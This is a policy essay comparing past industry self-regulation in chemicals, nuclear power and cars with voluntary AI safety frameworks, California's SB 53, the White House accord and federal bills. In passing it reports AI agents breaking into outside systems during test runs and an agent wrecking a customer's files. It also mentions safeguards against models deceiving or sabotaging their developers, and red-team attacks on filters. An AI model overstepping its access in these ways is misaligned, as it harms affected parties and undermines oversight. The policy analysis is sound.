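Without a common programme, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once all of them belong to Responsible Care, a careless company looks much like a careful one, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". This most helps the companies with the worst records, because campaigners, regulators and lawyers are most likely to pursue them. If nobody checks whether members do the work, those companies can get this protection with little effort or expense.

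Membership could also help a company argue in court that it had followed accepted practice and so had not been negligent. Wildeford hoped that common practice among AI developers would expose those that fell behind to lawsuits. The chemical case suggests that common practice can also protect them, if the practice is to have a policy rather than to achieve a result.

King and Lenox also noticed that the companies had cooperated to protect their reputation, which pollution affects only indirectly. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch suffer directly if the fish run out, but a trade association whose members pollute a river may be able to protect their reputation by changing what the public thinks about the river, even if they keep polluting it.

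### Fewer accidents but not less pollution

Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that the same programme had opposite effects on two of its goals. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for dirtier companies choosing to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69%.

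The accident figure needs care because members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute this to the plants that joined being more dangerous. To separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joined, they looked for something that would push a company to join but wouldn't itself affect accidents, and chose the share of the company's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules made companies cut these pollutants anyway, so a company with a large share gave up less by promising to reduce pollution.

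By this method, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme and had 1.32 with it. The 4.31 figure is nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants, so the estimate is plausible only if members' plants were extremely dangerous to begin with. A simpler method, which matches each member's plant with similar plants elsewhere, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate also passes only a weak test of statistical significance, and the effect on fatal accidents is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but a 69% reduction looks high.

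Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by the costs and benefits of each goal to the companies. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by giving safety more attention, which costs little. Workers also want a safe plant for their own sake. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and the law left several of the chemicals unregulated, so a company gained little by emitting less of them. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, describe how the programme got managers to give safety that attention. Chief executives had to sign the safety reports, and those from leading companies pressed the others to comply at quarterly regional meetings.

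### What outside certification added

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced a tougher programme in 2002. Members had to hire independent auditors from 2005, and all had to complete an audit by the end of 2007. King and Lenox's criticism may have helped to bring this about. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King mentions a federal report that credited their research with helping Responsible Care to "achieve its promise".

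The audits don't seem to have changed much. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, the start of certification had no discernible effect on emissions at members' plants compared with other plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant change. Both studies could have missed a small effect, but neither supports the idea that an outside auditor is enough to fix a weak programme.

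One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explain in a 2013 draft of the pollution study. The standard didn't limit emissions. The draft also reports that government rules covered 75% of what the original programme had asked for by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Members and non-members therefore had to do many of the same things by the time the auditors arrived, which left less for certification to add.

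The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. The 2024 edition reported a 2% rise since the same year, alongside a 14% increase in the number of facilities reporting. Neither edition compares members with other companies, so the figures don't show what effect the Responsible Care programme had.

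### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Within months, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. The standard account, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, draws on more than a hundred interviews. It describes appalling safety practices before the accident and gives the institute much of the credit for what Rees considers an extraordinary improvement.

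Under Responsible Care, chemical companies at first assessed themselves, while the institute sent inspectors to every US nuclear plant. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the government's nuclear inspectors, says the institute's inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look for trouble.

The operators also had a financial reason to care about each other's plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners contribute to the cost of a serious accident at any one plant. Devanney thinks the industry recognized this shared risk only after Three Mile Island. He adds that an operator outside the institute would have found it almost impossible to get insurance, so membership was voluntary in name only. This is one writer's opinion, but it plausibly explains why the operators let competitors' staff inspect their plants and took the results seriously.

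The institute could report its members to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, the institute has twice given the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then carried out an inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Such referrals were rare, but plant managers who knew the institute could make one had good reason to cooperate.

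It is harder to say how much safer the institute made the plants. Nearly all of them belonged to it, so nobody could compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident. Rees's interviews can show that people in the industry changed how they worked and credited the institute, but not what the NRC would have achieved without the institute.

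The arrangement has also failed at times. In the autumn of 2001, NRC inspectors prepared an emergency shutdown order for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio because they were worried about corrosion. Senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. The following February, workers found that fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel. Neither the regulator nor the plant's membership of the institute had prevented the damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 14 special inspections that the NRC began in 2010 after troubling events, safety equipment failures and security problems.

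### The 33/50 programme and promises of self-policing

Governments have run voluntary programmes too. In 1991 the EPA, through its 33/50 programme, asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule, and the programme looked like a great success.

But the EPA measured the fall from 1988, three years before it invited anyone to take part. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose releases stood at 100 in 1988, 80 in 1991 and 50 in 1995. Of the total reduction of 50, 20 came before the programme. If releases had kept falling at the earlier pace, they would have reached about 53 by 1995, so only about 3 of the 50 could be credited to the programme. The law was also already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals, which damage the ozone layer.

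Researchers therefore compared companies that took part with companies that didn't, but they still disagree. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues lists Khanna and Damon (1999) among those who found such programmes quite effective, and Gamper-Rabindran (2006) among those who found that 33/50 achieved little. Vidovic and Khanna reached the sceptical conclusion in earlier work, so they have taken a side in the dispute. Much of the disagreement comes from a problem that also arose with Responsible Care. Companies choose whether to join, and those that do may have been about to change anyway.

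Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to see which of those that had promised to police themselves followed through. Facilities kept the promise more often when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

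Self-policing works worst at facilities with poor records, where regulators would most like it to work. Short and Toffel conclude that it can build on companies' good intentions where they exist, but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Their result about threats also complicates the case for sanctions, because a company that promises something only to escape a penalty may do the minimum. Regular inspection, however, seems to help companies that already meant to comply.

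### Conditions that recur

King lists what effective programmes have in common: campaigners or the threat of regulation press members to comply, someone impartial checks what they do, and members have a forum for negotiating new rules. These cases fit his list fairly well. He and Lenox particularly stress penalties administered by "informed outsiders", because a trade association has neither the legal power nor much wish to punish its own members. The outsider need not be a government. The American film industry's trade association, for example, leaves film ratings to an independent board.

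Customers can take on part of this role. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that held certificates for international management standards. The companies complied more fully when their customers cared about compliance, monitored them and seemed likely to punish lapses, so a buyer could learn rather little from the certificate alone.

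A shared reputation gets companies to set up a programme but doesn't guarantee that it works. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people consider unsafe or untrustworthy. The chemical industry's reputation was as bad as any, but that wasn't enough to make its trade association's members cut pollution faster.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | US frontier AI companies, late 2026 |
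|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself | Experienced operators from the institute | The company, and some outside evaluators it has chosen |
| Penalty for ignoring the rules | Expulsion, never used | Referral to the NRC, trouble getting insurance | None in the White House accord |
| Shared losses | Reputation | Reputation, and accident costs under federal law | Reputation |
| Regulator's strongest power | Enforcing pollution laws, which left some chemicals out | Closing a plant | Fines under state law, but no power to halt a release |

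### How far the comparison holds for AI

Few companies can train a frontier model, which should make cooperation easier. In a small group, one or two large members may care enough about the common reputation to contribute more than their share, and members can't easily neglect the rules unnoticed. The nuclear institute had this advantage, but its members also competed much less because of regulation. An operator that closed a reactor for repairs did not have to fear that a rival would take its customers for good. AI companies do fear that, and much of what a rival's inspector would need to see is a trade secret. Some of their competitors are in China or France, out of reach of an American industry body.

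An accident at one AI company can hurt the others, as Anthropic warned its investors. Anthropic began searching its own test runs after OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which is some sign that companies act on this risk. But nuclear operators share the financial cost of an accident as well as the bad publicity. An AI company that expects only bad publicity from a rival's accident has less reason to demand access to that rival's laboratory, and may prefer to tell customers that its own models are safer.

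The comparison is less favourable for AI because the technology changes so quickly. Responsible Care took seven years to add a voluntary review by peers and sixteen to require outside certification. King and Lenox published their findings more than ten years after the programme began. Frontier AI companies replace their models within months, so they could release several generations before anyone found out that a similar programme didn't work. A nuclear inspector can also use the same expertise on a reactor for decades, while a test of whether people can jailbreak a model may be out of date by the next release. However, companies can correct a voluntary policy as quickly as they replace their models.

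Researchers could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because a law made every sizeable plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. King and Lenox write that their investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries. It would be very difficult in AI, where nobody has comparable yearly figures for the harm that each company's models do, and the scores given to AI companies rest largely on what those companies publish. Break-ins by AI agents are fairly easy to count once a company discloses them, but disclosure can take months. The worst harms are too rare to count. Nuclear safety has the same problem, which its regulator gets around partly by investigating near-misses. Anthropic's count of break-ins during its test runs is a useful figure of this kind, and would be more useful if every developer had to produce one.

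The difference between accidents and pollution suggests that AI companies will do best at preventing failures that also cost them money, such as an agent that exceeds its instructions and wrecks a customer's files. They should do worse where prevention is expensive and strangers bear the harm, as when a model helps someone build a weapon. Anthropic's filters against that kind of misuse are a partial exception. Short and Toffel's finding also suggests that the companies with the worst records, such as xAI, which received an F for safety in July, are unlikely to keep their promises.

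Under the White House accord, each company is asked to hire an auditor, but the accord doesn't specify the results that the company must achieve. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, had the same feature, which didn't work. That experience suggests that if the AI companies' auditors mostly confirm that a team and a process exist, the audits will change little. The auditors could do more by attacking the safeguards and reporting how often they got through.

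The nuclear industry had institute inspectors who knew how to run a reactor and a regulator, the NRC, that could close one. METR's staff at Anthropic have the skill, but no American regulator can stop a release based on their findings. Giving an agency that power would help only if it had enough expert staff to understand the findings and was willing to act on them. At Davis-Besse, NRC staff understood the danger, but their superiors still hesitated to impose a financial loss on one plant. A regulator asked to hold back a leading AI model would face far more pressure, from a company worth over a trillion dollars and from politicians who fear losing to China.

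## Whether voluntary action leads to law or delays it

An American regulator could stop a company from releasing a model only if a law gave it that power. Researchers disagree about whether voluntary measures bring such a law closer. The first laws on frontier AI require companies to do much of what some of them had already promised, which suggests that voluntary measures can help bring laws about. But experiments on environmental policy have found that people demand less of government once companies have offered to act.

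### From company frameworks to legal duties

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. His office called it the nation's first frontier AI safety law, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the safety chapter of a July 2025 code of practice sets out one way to meet them. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but the Act still applies to it.

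All three contain things that companies had put in their own safety frameworks.

| Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Company publishes it | Company publishes it | Company gives it to the EU's AI Office |
| Danger thresholds | Company sets them | Company sets them | Company sets them |
| Protection of model weights | Company describes its methods | Company describes its methods | Company names the attackers it aims to stop |
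| Report on a new model's risks | Published by the time of release | Published by the time of release | Sent to the AI Office |
| Report on serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

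Some companies were already using the first four practices before any of these laws existed. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", so its drafters clearly had existing practice in mind, although similar wording doesn't prove that legislators copied the companies. The laws did add deadlines for reporting incidents to a public authority.

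The EU code also keeps a form of the pause commitment. A company that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. The company writes the criteria for that judgement, though the AI Office can challenge them. Anthropic signed the code and dropped the pause commitment from its own policy seven months later.

California's SB 53 has in turn influenced Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework". That term, the revenue threshold and the definition of a catastrophe (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1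 billion in damage) all match SB 53. The draft goes further by requiring licensed auditors to check every six months whether a company is following its framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

### How SB 53 works

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have begun to. The count includes later fine-tuning. A developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year counts as a "large frontier developer" and has the heaviest duties. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advised companies to check both figures. A large developer must then do the following:

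1. Write, implement and publish a framework, as California Legislature's *SB 53* puts it. The framework has to explain how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and handles the risks of models it uses only internally.
2. Publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, with a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk and of what outside evaluators did.
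3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
4. Report critical safety incidents to the same office.
5. Give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish those who report a serious danger.

The company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it has to say what kind of information it removed and why.

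The law punishes a company for breaking its safety framework but does little to stop the company from weakening it. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test whether every new model could help someone make biological weapons. If the company releases a model without that test, the state's attorney general can sue for a fine of up to $1 million. But if the company deletes the promise first, it only has to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

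The fine is also small. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If a company were found to have broken the law, bad publicity and private lawsuits would probably hurt it more than the fine.

Companies have some choice about which promises become enforceable. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remained voluntary. Keeping the two separate lets Anthropic set ambitious goals in the RSP without risking a fine for missing them. It also means that readers can't assume the state will enforce a promise made in the RSP.

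The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, Fortune reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having high hacking ability, and the watchdog said OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against such a model acting deceptively or sabotaging its developers' work. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no court appears to have settled the question.

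Before the law took effect in 2026, a critic who caught a company departing from its framework could only complain in public. Now, as the dispute shows, the critic can also ask a state official to act. But the company chooses the framework's wording, and vague wording still protects it.

### What lawmakers left out

Karnofsky had hoped that governments would treat voluntary practice as a minimum and build on it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he observes that laws have so far required companies to have policies of this kind, but not to adopt specific, ambitious safeguards. SB 53, for instance, requires a company to describe how it protects its model weights, but a company with weak protection can comply by describing it accurately.

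Before legislators required companies to publish safety policies, California's legislature had tried something stronger. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after some were made, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. He did not argue that voluntary policies had made it unnecessary. This history weakens the view that lawmakers asked only for published policies because companies had shown they could live with them.

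The veto suggests that opposition from most large developers, along with the governor's doubts, did more to keep strict requirements out of California law than company frameworks did. A year later the same state senator, Scott Wiener, got a bill signed that stayed much closer to what companies were already doing. The frameworks may well have made this modest law possible after the stricter one failed.

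### Why a modest promise can stop a law

Economists have worked out how a voluntary measure could do the opposite. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett start from the fact that campaigning for a law takes money and effort. People will campaign only if the law would improve matters by more than the campaign costs. Let *h* be the harm that remains without a law, *s* the harm that would remain with one, and *K* the cost of the campaign. People will campaign when

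*h* − *s* > *K*.

Suppose an industry does harm of 100, a law would cut it to 30, and campaigning for the law would cost 40. The campaign is worthwhile because the law would prevent 70 of harm. If the industry voluntarily cuts the harm to 65, half the reduction the law would require, the law would prevent only 35 more. That is less than the campaign would cost, so the campaigners give up and the industry avoids the law.

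This can leave the public slightly better off. Harm of 65 without a campaign is better than harm of 30 plus a campaign that costs 40, if we ignore what the cuts cost the industry. But the remaining harm may fall on people who would never have paid for the campaign. Cutting the harm to 65 also wouldn't prevent the law if campaigning were cheaper. With a *K* of 20, the harm under the law plus the cost of the campaign would total 50, so the industry would have to cut the harm to 50 to prevent it.

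In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested how news of a voluntary programme by companies affects people's desire for government regulation. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that push for environmental rules. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

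The result for officials and activists matters most here. They have more influence than voters over what becomes law, and they know more about the issue, so one might expect a promise to reassure them less. However, the experiments measured what people said they wanted, and laws also depend on party leaders, lobbyists and the legislative calendar.

People seem to be less easily reassured when they know how little a measure will do. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax fell when participants could also choose a mild policy that enrolled households in green energy by default. The drop disappeared when the researchers explained how small the mild policy's effect would be and made the tax seem less costly, and people still supported the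 mild policy. The mild policy came from government, so the result may not carry over fully to companies. But the findings support the warning label that Campos wanted on voluntary safety policies, and they suggest that a company can limit how much its safeguards displace support for law by saying plainly what they don't cover.

### The European carmakers' promise

In the 1990s, the European Union wanted to cut the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre, the 1995 level, to 120. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to reach 140 by 2008, and Japanese and Korean carmakers later promised the same by 2009. The European Commission accepted these promises in place of a law, but said it would propose legislation if the industry fell short.

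The industry made progress but missed the target. The average new car sold in the EU in 2008 still emitted about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre. The Commission had expected this and announced in 2007 that it would legislate. The regulation that followed in April 2009 set a fleet average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 and fully in force from 2015. Manufacturers had to pay a fine for every gram over their limit, multiplied by the number of cars they sold.

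| Period | Arrangement | Fall in average emissions on the official test |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2008 | Mostly the voluntary promise | About 2.5 grams a year |
| 2008 to 2015 | Mostly the regulation | About 5 grams a year |

The faster fall in emissions after 2008 doesn't prove that the regulation caused it, since fuel prices and a recession also affected what people bought. Some of the fall also appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars used about 9% more fuel on the road than in official tests in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. Over those years, emissions fell by roughly 30% in official tests, but only about 8% on the road after correcting for this gap. A binding rule gives companies a strong reason to do well on whatever the regulator measures, so an AI law that relied on an easy safety test could improve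 test results more than actual safety.

The carmakers' promise probably delayed regulation, because the Commission had agreed to wait and see. Nobody knows by how much, since countries with large car industries might have blocked a law in 1998 anyway. The promise also helped the eventual law. The EU set up a system to collect emissions data for every new car so it could monitor the promise, and the regulation later needed the same data. And because the carmakers had promised a specific number by a specific date, they couldn't claim to have succeeded when they missed it.

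Eleven years passed between the promise and the regulation. An AI company may release a dozen models in that time, so legislators who want to copy this approach would need a much shorter trial and a law ready when it ends. The White House accord sets deadlines but no safety standard that a company could fail to meet, and no official has promised a law if the companies disappoint.

### The bill that the Senate blocked

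On 29 September 2026, the day Trump and six companies signed the accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a mandatory safety bill. Under the bill, as described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

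Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to Warner's request for unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can stop (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, and its failure is weak evidence of how many senators supported it.

The evidence suggests that the accord did not kill the bill. Cruz had been negotiating a different bill on catastrophic risk with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Hours before the signing, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that those talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the November election. Two weeks earlier, the Republican Rand Paul had blocked a bill from his own party that would have required a "kill switch" in advanced models, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’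 bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Both events came before the accord, so it could not have caused them.

Cruz's stated reasons also had little to do with the accord. He thought Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily. These may not have been his real reasons, but his views on state law and competition with China were well known before September.

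House Speaker Mike Johnson's response better supports the displacement theory. After the White House lunch that produced the accord, he pushed back on calls for regulation, declined to commit to any bill, and praised the industry's statement of principles and its layers of review. But he had already said the day before that Congress did not need to "hyper-regulate" AI, according to AFP's *AI bosses head to White House as safety pressure builds*. The accord gave him an argument for a position he already held, though that argument may still persuade colleagues who are less sure.

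Senator Thom Tillis, another Republican, saw the meeting as the start of a longer process. He wanted industry to work out which self-imposed rules it could operate under, perhaps with certification, and he expected legislatures to learn from this. Roger Williams, a House Republican, had also wanted to start with the private sector, according to Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*. If enough members of Congress reason this way, voluntary action could delay a law and then shape it, as it did with Europe's cars.

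A legislator who supported a bill like Warner's and then dropped it because of the accord would be clear evidence that voluntary action had displaced legislation. AP's December account of the obstacles to a federal law describes disagreement over state law, an unresolved question about a new Senate committee and Trump's dislike of anything that might hinder the industry. It doesn't mention anyone who withdrew support for a law because companies had signed the accord.

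Most of the leading American developers joined the accord, which is the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. Yet the accord doesn't seem to have calmed the public much. In a November exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Demand for regulation might have been even higher without the accord, but nobody ran the comparison needed to find out. Several signatories had also said that the accord was only a beginning or that law should follow, which probably made it less reassuring than a promise presented as a complete solution.

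Warner said he would keep pressing for his bill. By early December Congress had still not agreed on the core of a federal law, and any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. The Democrats will then hold both chambers, by 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Cruz told reporters he hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). But Trump can veto what they pass, and the Democrats alone don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

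### Attempts to override state law

A federal law could also weaken the rules that already exist, if it cancelled state laws and put less in their place. Lawyers call this preemption. Members of Congress and the president have tried it several times, while Congress has passed no binding safety rules of its own:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill and failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts.
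- In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.
- The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would have stopped states from regulating how companies build models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use them.
- In September 2026 a Senate draft combined a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

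Under the later proposals, companies would accept federal duties in exchange for a single set of rules. Whether that is good for safety depends on the terms. The June draft would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, according to Trahan's office in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Its audits would have been stricter than anything in SB 53, but the audits, the transparency duties and the freeze on state laws would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. If they expired, states that had stopped enforcing and improving their laws would have had to catch up.

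Labour unions and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the freeze, as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports. Brad Carson, the group's president, argued that the states had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled.

Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the draft's safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its sponsors want uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", a power that no voluntary framework gives to an outsider. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override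 only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, which would make the federal law the kind of minimum that Karnofsky had hoped for, since states could still go further.

State laws may push Congress to act. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that she had become more optimistic about a federal law, partly because several states had begun passing laws aggressively. A company that faces different rules in several states has more reason to want a federal law than one that faces no rules. So if voluntary frameworks helped California pass SB 53, they may also have indirectly helped bring a federal law closer.

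### What the companies lobbied for

Companies have sometimes offered voluntary arrangements as a substitute for law. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers work with the federal government voluntarily and get relief from state AI bills in return. That August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, the company asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. These proposals are stronger evidence that a company tried to displace law than timing alone would be, because OpenAI stated the exchange it wanted. The attempt largely failed, since Newsom signed SB 53 the next month.

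Anthropic took the other side on both questions. Amodei argued publicly against the ten-year ban on state regulation in June 2025, and an analysis for the California Assembly lists Anthropic among the supporters of SB 53. The same analysis lists two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opposing the bill, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, as opposing it unless amended. Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 required, so it had little to change, while the law put pressure on rivals that did less. A company's voluntary practices can therefore give it a commercial reason to support a law.

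A company that has paid for a safeguard gains if a law makes its rivals pay for it too, but this is a reason to support only laws that require what the company already does. It gains nothing from a rule that would stop its own next release. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, for instance, would make officials go to a judge before they could block a model.

Money has also gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman gave in a personal capacity, so his donations don't establish OpenAI's position. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Other legislators could see from the campaign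 against Bores that sponsoring an AI safety law might bring them a well-funded opponent, whether or not any company has a safety framework.

In the days around the accord, Amodei had a private dinner with Trump and then met Senate Republican leader John Thune, according to CBS News' *Trump, Johnson to meet with AI execs at White House*. Trump had said AI regulation would come up at the dinner. What Amodei asked either man to do about a particular bill is not public.

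Companies and their critics now want some of the same things. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, and he expected that part of the debate to move quickly. Companies had also tried these practices voluntarily. The two sides agree much less on the power to stop a release, which companies have so far kept for themselves.

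## Which measures to require and which to leave voluntary

It is more useful to ask whether the law should require each safety measure than to argue for or against voluntary measures in general, because some burden companies much more than others. Reporting an accident is a small burden for an AI company, but an order to stop training could make it lose its lead. General arguments tend to leave out this difference.

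### Four tests

1. How far does the company's cost exceed its own benefit? A company will adopt a safeguard unprompted if the accidents and penalties it avoids are worth more than the safeguard's cost and the customers it loses. The bigger the shortfall, the less anyone should rely on a promise.
2. How severe and irreversible is the harm? Waiting for an accident before legislating makes no sense if the first one could kill millions.
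3. Can outsiders verify the measure? If nobody can check a rule, honest companies pay for the safeguard and dishonest ones only claim to have it.
4. Does anyone yet know the right standard? Airlines developed many safety practices voluntarily before the US aviation regulator made them compulsory. A detailed rule written too early can lock in a bad method.

The cost gap and the severity of the harm show whether the state needs to act. The kind of rule that would work depends partly on what can be verified and what is known. If nobody knows the best method, for example, a law can still require a result, an inspection or a published report.

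The table applies the tests to four measures. The ratings are judgements, and someone who disagrees with one can see which conclusion would change.

| Measure | Cost beyond the company's own benefit | Harm | Can outsiders verify it? | Is the standard known? | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against help with biological weapons | Moderate | Extreme, irreversible | Fairly well, by attacking them | Partly | Require a result, leave the method open |
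| Protecting model weights from states | Very large | Severe, irreversible | Only in confidence | Only in part | Require basic steps now, with a dated goal for the rest |
| Reporting incidents | Small | Indirect | Partly | Mostly | Require now |
| Pausing training | Largest | Potentially extreme | The stop, but not easily the need for it | No | Let an authority order it case by case |

### Biological weapons and stolen weights

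Filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons use computing power and turn away some harmless customers. The company bears these costs, while most of the people protected are strangers to it. This is one reason to require the filters by law, and another is that an epidemic would do severe harm that nobody could reverse. Outsiders can also check the filters by paying skilled people to attack them and counting how often the attackers get dangerous help.

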